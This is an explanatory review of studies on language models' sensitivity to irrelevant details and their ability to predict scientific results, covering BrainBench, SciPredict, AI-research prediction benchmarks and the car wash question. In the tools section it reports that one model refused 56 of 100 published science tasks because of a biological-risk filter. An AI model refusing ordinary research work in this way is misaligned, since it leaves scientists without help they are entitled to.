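The −0.7 for DeepSeek is probably a misprint for −10.7, which would fit the overall figure. The researchers selected cases on which the physicians' answers were stable, so the physicians' stability in this table means little. The models' losses are more informative, and they are large for two models and modest for the other three, including GPT-4o. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that, even in these cases, two versions that get the same yes-or-no recommendation may not be medically equivalent. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), an earlier study, also found that models changed their treatment advice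 more than clinicians did when only gender or style changed.

### Why the two effects may share a cause

People usually include details for a reason. Most school math problems give only the numbers needed to solve them, and an article on electricity demand mentions a heatwave because it affects demand. A model trained on such texts would learn to treat an added detail as a reason to change its answer. This would help it forecast electricity demand when a prompt mentions a heatwave, but it would lead to mistakes on arithmetic problems that include irrelevant numbers.

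A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Let ρ be the probability that the model uses an added detail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it answers correctly 90% of the time when it treats the detail properly, and 10% of the time when it does not. Then

accuracy when the detail matters = 0.1 + 0.8ρ

accuracy when it does not = 0.9 − 0.8ρ

With ρ = 0.8, these are 0.74 and 0.26, and with ρ = 0.2 they are reversed. They add up to 1 for any ρ, so a model that treats all details alike can improve on one kind of question only by getting worse on the other. To improve on both, it has to use relevant details more often than irrelevant ones.

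The instruction to ignore irrelevant information seems to have helped Codex in this way. If it had only made the model use fewer details, accuracy should have fallen on ordinary problems, where nearly every number is needed. But accuracy on those problems showed no clear change, going from 60.3% to 58.8% with one kind of prompt and from 59.8% to 60.3% with another.

Other results support a shared cause. Irrelevant sentences do more harm when they resemble relevant ones, as the effects of topic and names show. Gema and colleagues read the models' reasoning on the fruit questions and found that the models tried to use everything in the prompt. In another test, Claude Opus 4 predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were by far the best predictor, but the longer the model reasoned, the more weight it gave to sleep and stress. Solved examples largely corrected this. Models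 may be especially likely to use a number, such as the short distance in a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash.

But failing to recognise that a detail is irrelevant cannot fully explain these errors. Jiang and colleagues collected 538 cases in which an added sentence turned GPT-3.5's correct answer into a wrong one. When they asked the model separately whether the problem contained anything irrelevant, it identified the added sentence in 378 cases (70%). The separate question may have helped the model find the sentence by leading it to look for irrelevant information.

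The results with random documents are also hard to explain this way. On the science questions, adding an unrelated document lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 12.4 points, almost as much as adding a text written to resemble the question (14.6 points). Extra text may simply make it harder for a model to keep track of the question. The medical results raise a different problem, because DeepSeek's accuracy fell by more than 12 points when a detail was removed, in this case signs of gender.

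The most direct test would vary how often details matter in a model's training. Lee and colleagues did something close to this with a small Qwen model. It averaged 24.6 on their tests when the prompts contained misleading text similar to the question, and telling it to be careful hardly helped (25.0). Training that rewarded correct answers raised the average to 31.5, and also rewarding the model for finding the useful information raised it to 33.4. But training it to imitate good answers to prompts with distracting text lowered the average to 16.7, which they attribute to the model forgetting other skills. So training can change the habit, but examples of useless details are not enough by themselves.

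## Language models against neuroscientists

The abstract of a scientific paper usually explains in a few sentences why the researchers ran an experiment, how they ran it and what they found. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could use the background and method as context to recognise the real finding, and whether they did so better than neuroscientists.

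The BrainBench benchmark has 200 test cases based on 2023 abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Each case pairs the original abstract with a version in which a neuroscientist changed the result but not the background or method. The change might swap the roles of two brain regions or turn "decreases" into "increases". To keep the altered version coherent, the neuroscientist also had to change any later sentence that would have given the answer away. The test-taker picks the abstract that seems real, and a random guess is right half the time. An unrelated test, also called *BrainBench* (2026), consists of 100 commonsense brainteasers.

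### How perplexity makes the choice

The human experts saw both versions and clicked on one. The models never saw the two together and never answered in words. Instead, the researchers gave a model each version separately and measured its perplexity, the same gauge of how poorly a model predicts a text that Kim used. For an abstract X of t tokens,

PPL(X) = exp[ −(1/t) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) ]

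where p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 1 means that the model was certain of every token. A perplexity of 10 means that it did as well, on average, as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time.

The version with the lower perplexity counts as the model's choice, and the gap between the two perplexities counts as its confidence. In an example from *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (Luo, Ramscar and Love, 2024), the original has a perplexity of 1.459 and the altered version 2.173, so the model picks the original with a gap of 0.714. Dividing 1 by each perplexity gives the typical probability of a token, which is 0.69 for the original and 0.46 for the altered version.

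Gaps in real cases must be far smaller, because the two versions share most of their words. In an abstract of 200 tokens, the illustration's figures would make the original more than 10³⁴ times as probable as the altered version. Suppose instead that the versions differ in one word, which has a probability of 0.3 in the original and 0.1 in the altered version. If all the other probabilities are equal, the perplexity rises by only about 0.5%, for example from 8.00 to 8.04, which is still enough to decide the choice.

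The opening sentences are the same in both versions, so their probabilities cancel out. If the versions also have the same number of tokens, the model chooses correctly when

p(real result | background and method) > p(altered result | background and method)

where "result" means everything from the first changed word onwards. This is the p(answer | prompt) of the first section, with the abstract's own opening as the prompt.

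The researchers also put the same two sentences before every abstract, telling the model that it was a neuroscientist with deep knowledge of the field and that an abstract from a neuroscience publication followed. Every score therefore comes from a prompt with an expert role and a domain label, which probably added little because the abstracts were so plainly about neuroscience.

### The experts and the scores

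The researchers recruited 202 people through social media and an email newsletter. They excluded 31 for failing a simple attention check, never using the rating sliders or admitting to cheating. The remaining 171 had an average of 10.1 years' experience in neuroscience and included 51 doctoral students, 43 postdoctoral researchers, 43 academic staff and 18 people who had not yet started a doctorate. Each participant judged six of the 200 cases and three from a further set of 100 that GPT-4 had written. Further exclusions, such as abstracts that a participant recognised, left 1,011 judgements on the main set, or about five per case.

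The experts were right 63.4% of the time. Fifteen models from 2022 and 2023, with about 7 to 180 billion weights, averaged 81.4%. If test-takers guess at random whenever they don't know the answer, the experts knew 27% of the answers and the models 63%. Every model also beat the experts in each of the five subfields, which ranged from behaviour and cognition to cells and molecules. The cases written by GPT-4 gave similar results, though with a smaller gap.

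Greater expertise helped people only a little. When the researchers kept only the top fifth of judgements on each case, ranked by people's self-rated expertise on that abstract, accuracy was 66.2%. However, the lowest rating in this group was only about 50 out of 100, so few participants can have been judging work close to their own. They also had to answer without looking anything up. The models were therefore compared with the unaided judgement of neuroscientists from across the field. A specialist with a day to search the literature might do much better.

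Models with 7 billion weights did about as well as the largest. Versions trained for conversation scored about two to four percentage points lower than their base models. Luo and colleagues suspect that this training interferes with scientific inference, and argue that asking a model in words can be less reliable than reading its probabilities. Which method is more reliable may depend on the task, since asking worked better for the small models in *Inside-Out*.

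### Confidence and disagreement

To test whether confidence tracked accuracy, the researchers sorted each model's choices by the gap in perplexity and divided them into 20 groups of ten. For all fifteen models, groups with larger gaps contained more correct choices. The experts also tended to be right more often when they rated their confidence higher. The researchers call this calibration, but it is a weaker property than stated confidence matching the share of correct answers. The gap in perplexity can rank a model's choices from less to more reliable, but because it is not a probability, it doesn't show how likely any one choice is to be right.

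Models and experts also had difficulty with different abstracts. The correlation in difficulty averaged 0.75 between two models but only 0.15 between a model and the experts. Each abstract had only about five human judgements, so random variation would keep the second figure low. Still, some of the difference is probably real, because combining the judgements of people and models gave better results than using either alone. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* studied these combinations on the GPT-4 cases, where the gap between model and experts was smaller and the experts therefore had more to contribute.

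### Removing the background and method

Luo and colleagues tested how much the models relied on context by giving them only the sentences that contained a changed result. Accuracy fell sharply. The researchers conclude that the models had been combining information from the whole abstract, including the background and method.

In another test, they swapped sentences between abstracts from the same subfield, so the results no longer belonged to the study described around them. Accuracy was lower than with the intact abstract but higher than with single sentences. General context about the subfield therefore seems to have helped somewhat, and the details of the specific study helped more.

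Part of the drop with single sentences could also come from the way they were scored. Many abstracts contain several changed results. With the full text, the model's score adds up the evidence from all of them, but in the shortened test the researchers scored each sentence separately and took the average. Suppose an abstract has three changed sentences, and each alone points to the right version 65% of the time. If the three are independent, a majority of them will be right 72% of the time, even if the background contributes nothing.

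Exchanging sentences avoids much of this problem because the number of results stays the same. But it puts a result into the wrong study, which might mislead a model as well as deprive it of helpful context. Neither test cleanly measures what the background and method add.

The drop makes it less likely that the models were only picking the original by its smoother style. People who rewrite a result may produce slightly unnatural sentences, but if style were the whole explanation, the changed sentences should have been nearly as easy to spot on their own.

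The researchers also tracked Mistral 7B's scores word by word. They found that in 20% of cases the scores favoured the altered version at the first changed word but the original by the end, so later sentences can evidently outweigh an early mistake.

### Checks for memorised abstracts

A model trained on the original abstracts would assign them a higher probability. The training data for Llama 2, Galactica and Falcon ended in 2022, but it could have included preprints, which many neuroscientists post months before their paper appears in a journal. Luo and colleagues therefore ran several checks for such overlap.

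One compares a model's perplexity with the output of zlib, an ordinary compression program that knows nothing about the subject:

ratio = (compressed size of the text) / (perplexity of the text)

A high ratio means the text is hard to compress but easy for the model to predict, which suggests memorisation. The Gettysburg Address, which must have appeared many times in the models' training data, showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts did not.

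This evidence is weaker than it seems. The researchers knew which scientific articles some of the models had trained on, and the ratios for those articles largely overlapped with the ratios for articles the models had never seen. The test can detect a famous speech, but apparently not a paper that appeared in the training data once. Luo and colleagues hypothesize that models retain such papers as general patterns instead of exact wording, which would explain the overlap.

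Another check for memorisation used publication dates. Abstracts from early 2023 are more likely than those from late 2023 to have had a preprint in the training data, so memorisation should make them easier. For three of the largest models, the correlation between date and difficulty was between −0.03 and 0.03, which is practically zero.

The most convincing check was to train a model on known data. Luo, Sun and Love (2024) trained GPT-2, a small model design from 2019, only on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022 (*Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*). The training data contained no preprints or BrainBench abstracts. The table compares the results with those of other models.

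| Test-taker | Weights | Training text | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | – | – | 63.4 |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | Neuroscience only | 63 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | Neuroscience only | 72 |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | General | 70.5 |
| Phi-3 | 3.8 billion | General | 82.5 |
| Average of the fifteen models | About 7–180 billion | Mostly general | 81.4 |

The larger GPT-2 beat the experts even though it could not have seen the answers. A model can therefore outscore the experts without remembering the answers, though memory may still have contributed to the 81.4%.

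### Training on more neuroscience

The smallest GPT-2 learned from 1.3 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the amount used for Llama 2. To match the experts, it also needed a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) made from neuroscience papers. About 25% of this tokenizer's vocabulary related to neuroscience, compared with 12% for the standard one, and it kept more technical terms whole. Training with the standard tokenizer worked less well. Alternatively, a GPT-2 that had already learned from general web text reached 63.5% after further training on the same papers.

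Luo, Rechardt and colleagues also trained Mistral 7B further on this literature. They left its original weights unchanged and trained about 629 million additional ones, 8% of the total. The resulting model, BrainGPT, scored 3% higher on BrainBench, or about six more correct answers out of 200.

They call the improvement significant, but their statistical test compared the perplexity of the real abstracts before and after training. Training on neuroscience text should lower the perplexity of any abstract in the field, whether its result is real or altered. The test therefore shows that the model became more familiar with the field's language, but the gain of six answers could still be due to chance.

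### Learning neuroscience backwards

A small model that can match experts by predicting words may not have to read as people do. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo and colleagues tested this by training three sizes of GPT-2 on the same papers with every character in reverse order, so that "cortex" became "xetroc". They reversed the test abstracts too. The backward models scored slightly higher than forward ones of the same size, though the difference could be due to chance. The largest model beat the human experts whether it was trained forward or backward.

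In *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) later found mistakes in this experiment. The forward and backward models used different tokenizers, so they had not learned from the same tokens in opposite orders. The experiment also left out the marker that begins each text, so the forward models never had to predict a text's first token and the backward models never had to predict its last.

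After correcting both errors, they trained 27 new models and again found no significant difference in BrainBench accuracy between forward and backward models. They did not replicate the first study's finding that backward models agreed less with experts about which abstracts were difficult. In the first study, the correlations with expert judgments were 0.05 for backward models and 0.13 for forward models. The new correlations were 0.10 and 0.12, a difference that could easily be chance.

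The 2025 study also explains why the result is less strange than it looks. By the rules of probability, for two words A and B,

p(A) · p(B | A) = p(B) · p(A | B)

A perfect model would assign an abstract the same perplexity forward or backward, because the probability of a text of any length is the same whichever end the model starts from. For example, if p(A) = 0.2 and p(B | A) = 0.3, the pair has a probability of 0.06. If p(B) = 0.1, then p(A | B) must be 0.6, which again gives 0.06. Real models came close to matching in the two directions, although the forward ones predicted the text slightly better.

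Token order still matters for learning. Nine of the 27 models trained on tokens in a fixed scrambled order and became much worse at predicting text. The researchers could not test these nine on BrainBench because the scrambling works only on texts of a set length.

The backward models read an abstract's conclusion first, then the results and finally the method, so they cannot be predicting a result from a method in the usual sense. Their BrainBench score, like a forward model's, reflects how well all the parts of an abstract fit together.

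### Patterns in a literature

Luo and colleagues infer that these models are general pattern learners, and that their success with text is poor evidence that they read as humans do. No person could learn neuroscience from text with its letters reversed, yet models trained on such text matched those trained on normal text. A model with only 124 million weights also scored at expert level, which supports the same conclusion because a model that small is unlikely to reason much about brain circuits.

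The inference is strongest for the small models. Nobody trained the larger models backwards, and the smallest GPT-2 scored about 18 points below their average. The larger models' extra accuracy could come from more of the same patterns or from something closer to reasoning about mechanisms.

A model can predict a result correctly whether or not it reads like a person. The BrainBench researchers suspect that predicting neuroscience results is mostly a matter of weighing many weak, noisy clues from thousands of papers. They suggest testing this with step-by-step reasoning, which should improve predictions if the task works like deduction but not if it depends on many small signals. They leave the job of explaining the results to people. The reversed-text study rejects the description of models as "stochastic parrots", meaning systems that merely repeat likely sequences of words, because the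 patterns models extract are complex.

This reply holds for the score itself but doesn't settle what the score measures. BrainBench counts the published result as the correct answer. Some published findings fail to replicate, and a model that had learned which results neuroscientists tend to report would do well even on those. BrainBench therefore measures agreement with the literature, which is close to accuracy only where the literature is sound.

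A model that relies on past patterns should also be worst at predicting findings that break with earlier work. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that if scientists abandon a study because a model predicts a different result, they may miss an error in the literature that the study would have exposed.

### Why the task suited the models

The task favoured the models in several ways. Somebody else had already chosen the question, designed and run the experiment, and narrowed the possible results to two. A scientist planning a study has to do all of this, and the hardest part is often thinking of the possible results.

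The field also mattered because neuroscience has an enormous literature in which single studies are often unreliable, so it helps to have read a great many of them. BrainGPT's extra training alone covered 332,807 abstracts and 123,085 full articles. A person reading ten abstracts a day would need about 90 years to finish the abstracts. The experts had to rely on what they remembered of a much smaller selection, often from a different subfield.

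The models' advantage might shrink in a field with few papers, or where a result follows from a short argument that an expert can check. Later tests in other sciences give some evidence on this. BrainBench is still in use, and *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models in science, lists it as a neuroscience benchmark.

### Narrowly superhuman models

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, a 2021 essay by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defines a narrowly superhuman model as one that is, or could become, better at a particular task than some large group of people. Such a model need not beat the best human or be good at anything else. By this definition, the BrainBench models are narrowly superhuman compared with the 171 neuroscientists, even if they would fail at simple everyday reasoning.

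Cotra's main example was health advice from GPT-3. She thought the model had probably learned enough about symptoms and remedies to give better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But it tended to continue a prompt as a random internet user might, so its answers could fall well short of what it had learned. She asked how people can get the best advice from a model that has learned more about a subject than they have, and how they can tell whether they have succeeded.

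A role such as "You are a doctor" is one attempt at this, with the mixed results described earlier. Cotra was more interested in training. She proposed "sandwiching", in which a model's ability lies between those of two groups of people. For example, researchers could train a model to answer economics questions using feedback from economists. They would then look for a way for people who know little economics to train it equally well, perhaps by dividing up the questions or having other models explain the terms. To see how close they had come, they would compare the result with the version trained by economists.

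The experts score below the model on BrainBench, so the published results serve as the comparison because no group more capable than the model is available. Cotra suggested something similar for a model that picks shares better than any analyst. Researchers could compare a model trained on analysts' opinions with one trained on how prices moved over the following year.

An answer key like this makes BrainBench an easier problem than health advice. The researchers had reason to trust perplexity only after checking that the version with the real result usually had the lower score. A neuroscientist could use the same method before an experiment by writing an abstract for each possible outcome and comparing their perplexities, but only the experiment would show whether the model was right in that case.

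Cotra also reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of AI, would say GPT-3 has medical knowledge "buried inside it" and the task is to extract it. This assumes that the model has some way of telling sound advice from unsound. It might instead have learned a jumble of claims with nothing to mark the good ones, in which case no prompt could sort them. On BrainBench, the models separated real results from false ones about four times out of five, but the false results were newly invented and no journal had printed them. In medicine, choosing the less surprising statement could mean choosing a popular error over correct but less common advice.

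## Predicting experiments across the sciences

On BrainBench, the models only had to pick the real result out of two. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test, with 405 questions about real experiments in 33 specialised fields. Half of the questions come from biology and a quarter each from physics and chemistry. The experiments all come from papers published after 31 March 2025, a cutoff the researchers chose because it was later than the models' training data. They also turned off web search so that the models could not look up the answers.

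Each question describes what the scientists studied, what they did to it and what they measured. One describes a device that produces a beam of cold rubidium atoms, including the tuning and angle of its lasers. Multiple-choice questions with three or four options make up 40% of the set. Another 32% require an answer in words, which a model grades against expert-written criteria. The remaining 28% require a number, which must fall within a range that experts considered reasonable.

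### Models and experts about level

A separate group of specialists, three-quarters of them with doctorates, answered the questions for comparison and got about 20% right. The fifteen models scored between 14% and 26%. They included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are now about a year old, and some much weaker models.

The best score is about six points above the experts', or some 24 questions. With 405 questions, chance gives the experts' score a margin of about four points either way, so the lead is small and uncertain. The lowest score is close to what guessing would give. If each multiple-choice question has one correct option, answering those at random and getting all the other questions wrong would score 10–13%.

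The experts did worst in chemistry, answering 8.8% correctly, against 23.2% in biology and 26.0% in physics. If they had scored as well in chemistry as in biology, their total would have been about 24%. Sehwag and colleagues matched experts to questions by speciality, but their list of assignments puts zoology under laser physics and software engineering under immunology. Perhaps some experts named several specialities, but some may still have been answering questions outside their own research areas.

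The models did best on multiple-choice questions and worst on numerical ones. When the researchers removed the options from the multiple-choice questions and asked for an answer in words, accuracy fell in almost every model. The experiments were the same, so listing the possible results helps the models, and part of their success on BrainBench may have depended on it.

### Knowing which results are predictable

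The experts and the models also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict the result without running the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time when they gave the lowest rating and about 80% of the time when they gave the highest. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave, and their ratings of confidence and difficulty were no more informative.

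If accuracy was 20% overall and at least 5% at every rating below the experts' top one, at most a fifth of the questions can have received the top rating. The 80% accuracy on those questions may therefore rest on a few dozen answers, but a sample that small can't explain a 75-point gap.

The models were also more accurate on the questions that experts rated as feasible, so the experts' ratings evidently reflected something about the questions themselves, beyond whether the experts knew the answers. The models' own ratings did not reflect this, although the models had the same description of the experiment.

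### Who writes the background

Sehwag and colleagues gave the models the same questions with different background information. The experts who built the benchmark had written a list of relevant facts for each question, mostly from earlier studies that the paper cited. Adding this list raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average, and by 1.2 to 5.8 depending on the model. The models' stated confidence stayed about the same.

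When the researchers turned the listed facts into questions, every model could already answer more than 70% of them. They then gave each model only the facts behind the questions it could not answer, and nearly all the models did worse than with the full list. Stating a fact in the prompt can therefore help even a model that already stores it, as Gekhman and colleagues found with lists of related facts for simpler questions.

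The models were usually less accurate with background they had written themselves than with none. Adding it to the experts' list rarely helped either. Yu and colleagues found the opposite on everyday questions, where a model's own facts improved its answers. The relevant facts are fairly obvious for a question about mosquito nets, but choosing them is a large part of the problem for a new experiment, and a plausible but irrelevant fact can lead to a wrong prediction.

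The experts chose the facts with the published result in front of them, so their selection could hint at the result even if they never stated it. The 3-point gain may therefore overstate what a scientist could achieve by writing background before an experiment.

### Records from the same setting and from others

A laboratory can usually supply the results of its own earlier experiments, which are more specific than general background. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, tested how much such results help in AI research. They collected 2,653 records from nine research settings, each with its own model, training data and scoring method. Each record describes a change, such as a new learning-rate schedule, and the gain or loss that followed. Claude Opus 5 had to predict the gain from changes it had not seen, without tools or web search.

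The main measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the predicted order of the changes with the measured one. For n items without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between an item's two ranks. A perfect order gives 1, a reversed one −1, and random orders average 0. If a model ranks four changes correctly except that it swaps the top two, the sum of squares is 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

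For each of five settings, Wang and colleagues gave Claude records from that same setting. In another comparison, they used five settings in which researchers train small language models from scratch, and for each one gave Claude only records from the other four. The table shows average rank correlations. Two simple statistical methods received the same records, to show what the records could contribute without a language model.

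| Method | Records from the same setting | Records from other settings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude without records | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Average of the most similar past changes | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Ridge regression | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Claude with records | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Records from the same setting raised Claude's correlation by 0.27, and records from elsewhere raised it by 0.10. These gains are not directly comparable because the two columns cover different settings and Claude started from a higher score in the second. Only one setting, a small model called OLMo3-100M, appears in both columns. For that model, records from the same setting raised the correlation by 0.28 and records from elsewhere raised it by 0.14, though on different test items. For two of the five settings in the second column, the improvement could be due to chance.

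In a fairer comparison, Wang and colleagues gave Claude either 244 local records or 244 outside ones and simulated five research projects on OLMo3-100M. In each of eight rounds, 16 new ideas arrived and Claude chose three to test. The best gain it found was 15.8% larger with local records than with no starting records, and 11.6% larger with outside ones. The outside records therefore gave about three-quarters of the benefit of the local ones, although five projects are too few to measure the difference well. Claude also saw the results of its own earlier choices, so it acquired some local records in every condition. The outside records were fairly close to the local ones, since they came from similar small models that the researchers scored on the same tests.

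Records from other settings can mislead a method that doesn't account for where they came from. One proposed change was a variant of Muon, a rule for updating a model's weights during training. It had mostly helped in other settings, so the method based on similar past changes predicted a gain of 0.018. But this setting already used Muon, and the change made the result worse by 0.036. Claude, using only the description of the setting, had predicted that the change would worsen the result by 0.035.

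Adding records improved predictions much more than adding reasoning. On OLMo3-100M, raising Claude's effort from the lowest level to the highest improved the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest effort raised it to 0.89. Across thirteen models, the weakest with records (0.64) did slightly better than the strongest without them (0.62). The study had no human participants, so it cannot show whether a researcher with the same records would have done better.

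### How fast predictions are improving

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured progress on a similar task and also compared models with people, but in separate tests. For the prediction test, they took 1,173 experiments from earlier attempts at four AI research problems. A model read the problem, the planned experiment and the results of the previous experiments in the same attempt, then predicted the next score. The error was

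error = |predicted score − actual score| / (average change between earlier scores)

with a maximum of 2. If earlier scores typically moved by 0.02 from one experiment to the next, a prediction that misses by 0.01 has an error of 0.5.

Repeating the last score gives an average error of 0.608. Even a perfect predictor would have an error of at least about 0.211, because the same experiment gives slightly different results each time. The models' error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, and the best models have closed roughly half of the gap between those two figures. If the trend holds, models will have closed 90% of the gap by October 2030, give or take about a year.

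In the main test, models and 24 human experts chose which experiments to run on eight problems. Each participant had up to 40 hours on one specialised processor. A separate model wrote the code for everyone, so that programming skill would not affect the result. For each problem, the researchers compared how much processor time each model and the best human attempt needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate, it would need about 17 hours to reach a score that took a person 40 hours.

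On this measure, the leading models have doubled their efficiency every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of how long they took, have improved much more slowly, and Opus 5.5 ended only 14% above the experts. Models thus seem to be improving faster at choosing experiments than at predicting their results. This is possible because a model that can test its ideas doesn't have to be right the first time.

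That advantage depends on quick, reliable feedback. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn tested an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, without showing it the scoring method or the scores. Its efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. However, the experts in this comparison still had their scores, and with only four problems the drop could be chance.

People still judged individual results better than Claude Fable 5.1 did. The strongest human participants began by measuring how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. The model rarely repeated an experiment, so it had less basis for telling a real improvement from luck.

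### What tools add

SciPredict allowed no tools, and the models it tested are no longer the strongest. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve recent models web access, a computer with a graphics processor and up to eight hours per task. The models had to rank a set of experiments by outcome, for example 13 versions of a chemical reaction by how much product each yields. The benchmark has 100 tasks from published papers in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine, and 16 from unpublished laboratory work.

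Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average rank correlation on the published tasks, 0.478, but it refused 56 of the 100, mostly in chemistry, biology and medicine, because of a safety filter for biological risks. GPT-6 Astra completed all of them and scored 0.431. A typical attempt by any of the models put 64% of pairs of experiments in the right order, where guessing would give 50%.

The models would probably score higher on ordinary experiments. Tu and colleagues left out series in which the outcome simply rises or falls with one quantity, and they chose many of the tasks partly because they were difficult for GPT-6 Astra. They report no results for human specialists, so the benchmark does not show whether the models outperform them.

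The models could have found or remembered some of the published results, although the rules forbade using them. In 42% of attempts, the model's report disclosed that it recalled some results. These attempts scored no better than the others once the researchers adjusted for the task and the model. The unpublished experiments give stronger evidence, because their results can't have been in any training data. Twelve of the thirteen model set-ups did better than chance on the unpublished tasks, and the other had completed only two of them.

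General knowledge could still account for much of that success. In one unpublished task, the models ranked solutions of a lithium salt by how well they conduct electricity, and every model scored between 0.89 and 0.95. In another, the models ranked similar solutions by the range of voltages each can withstand, and no model scored above 0.07. Chemists have long studied the conductivity of such solutions, so the usual pattern may have been in the models' training data even if these measurements were not.

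Running a simulation made no detectable difference to scores on average. GPT-6 Astra took nearly five times as long at its highest reasoning setting as at the medium one and scored 0.022 lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When models revised a complete ranking, they made it worse about as often as better.

In a few tasks, however, a calculation seems to have produced the gain. In one, the model had to predict the response of a strain sensor at four temperatures. In ten of the thirteen set-ups, the model assumed a steady rise or fall with temperature and scored 0.222 or −0.222. Opus 5.5 spent more than seven hours simulating the contacts between grains in the sensor's film and scored 0.978. After its first draft it reordered 27 pairs, 26 of them correctly, so the improvement came during the work and not from an early guess. Some of the improvement may have been luck, since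 the model reported that three of the temperatures were nearly tied and that its confidence was low.

Another task asked which of eight boron compounds re-emits the largest share of the light it absorbs. All nine set-ups ran quantum-chemical calculations for about five to eight hours. The correct ranking depended mostly on the processes that drain energy from the light-emitting state. The five set-ups that ranked the compounds by these processes scored 0.55 to 0.88, while the four that ranked them mainly by how strongly that state emits light scored −0.50 to 0.17.

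Calculation was not always necessary. On a task about cancer cells under drug treatment, a DeepSeek model got the best score, 0.809, in under 15 minutes. It looked up which cell lines carried the mutation that the drug targets and predicted that those lines would decline.

When the models could not identify what controlled the outcome, they tended to use the same simple assumptions. A quarter of their rankings followed a single condition, such as temperature or concentration, almost perfectly, compared with 11% of the measured results. The models' rankings agreed with each other more (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33), so agreement between models is again weak evidence that they are right.

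### The price of not knowing

Language models have most clearly outperformed specialists when they could choose between two given results, as on BrainBench, or try an idea, see the score and try again, as on *TasteVal*. On most SciPredict questions they could do neither, and their lead nearly disappeared. To beat specialists at prediction without such help, a model would have to identify which facts decide the result. The SciPredict models could not do this reliably, even when they had stored most of those facts. Records from the same laboratory make this easier because they show what has affected results there before.

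A user also needs to know which predictions to act on. Suppose a laboratory has 100 planned experiments and skips the 20 whose results seem most predictable. An expert who is right on 80% of those 20 and 5% of the rest gets 16 + 4 = 20 right. A model that is right on 20% of experiments, however predictable it rates them, also gets 20 right. But for the skipped experiments, the laboratory accepts 4 wrong results if it relies on the expert and 16 if it relies on the model. The 20/80 split is invented, but the percentages come from SciPredict. A specialist could decide which questions are predictable and let the model answer only those, since the models' accuracy did follow the experts' ratings.

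In 63 of the reports that Tu and colleagues collected, the model estimated its own rank correlation. The estimates were too high by 0.20 on average, in line with the overconfident intervals in studies of priors. They were also almost unrelated to the actual scores (a correlation of 0.13), so subtracting 0.20 from each would correct the average but not show which rankings were good.

Models can also be systematically underconfident, as they were in a test described in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026). The models read a series of real biological results and gave the probability that a hypothesis was true. The researchers used the Brier score, which averages (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. If 30% of hypotheses are true, a forecaster who ignores the evidence and always answers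 0.3 scores 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. The leading models did about as well as a forecaster of this kind.

The researchers further trained a model using scoring rules that reward it most for reporting its actual probability estimates. Its probabilities became better calibrated and separated true hypotheses from false ones more clearly. When choosing experiments one after another, it was 2.5 times as efficient as the best general model. The training used results already in the prompt, so it may help less when a model has to judge whether it can predict an experiment from the description alone.

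## The car wash question

In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away in order to wash a car. ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all recommended walking. But the car has to be at the car wash, so the right answer is to drive.

The question requires no specialist knowledge. The short distance is a salient cue, a conspicuous detail that sways the answer whether or not it should. The need to bring the car is a hidden constraint, an unstated condition that the answer must meet.

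Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to the models for Opper, a company that offers access to many models through one service. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and explain why. On a single try, 42 chose "walk". Over ten more tries each, five models were always right, 15 were sometimes right and 33 were never right, for a total of 106 correct answers out of 530. Success did not closely follow general ability. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, an old and cheap model, was right all ten times, while the later and larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was right four times.

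A correct answer could also rest on bad reasoning. Perplexity's Sonar first recommended driving because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In the next ten tries, it gave the same argument but recommended walking.

Opper also had 10,000 people answer the question, and 71.5% of them chose to drive. Some of the others may have clicked without thinking, but surely they knew that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed. Likewise, a model's wrong answer is weak evidence that it doesn't know this.

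### Facts about the car or an order of reasoning

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested which additions to a prompt correct the mistake. The experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a distance of 100 metres, with 20 trials per condition.

| Added to the question | Answers recommending driving |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| An expert role | 0% |
| Role and facts about the user | 30% |
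| Role and an order of reasoning | 85% |
| Role, order of reasoning and facts | 95% |
| All of these and some background | 100% |

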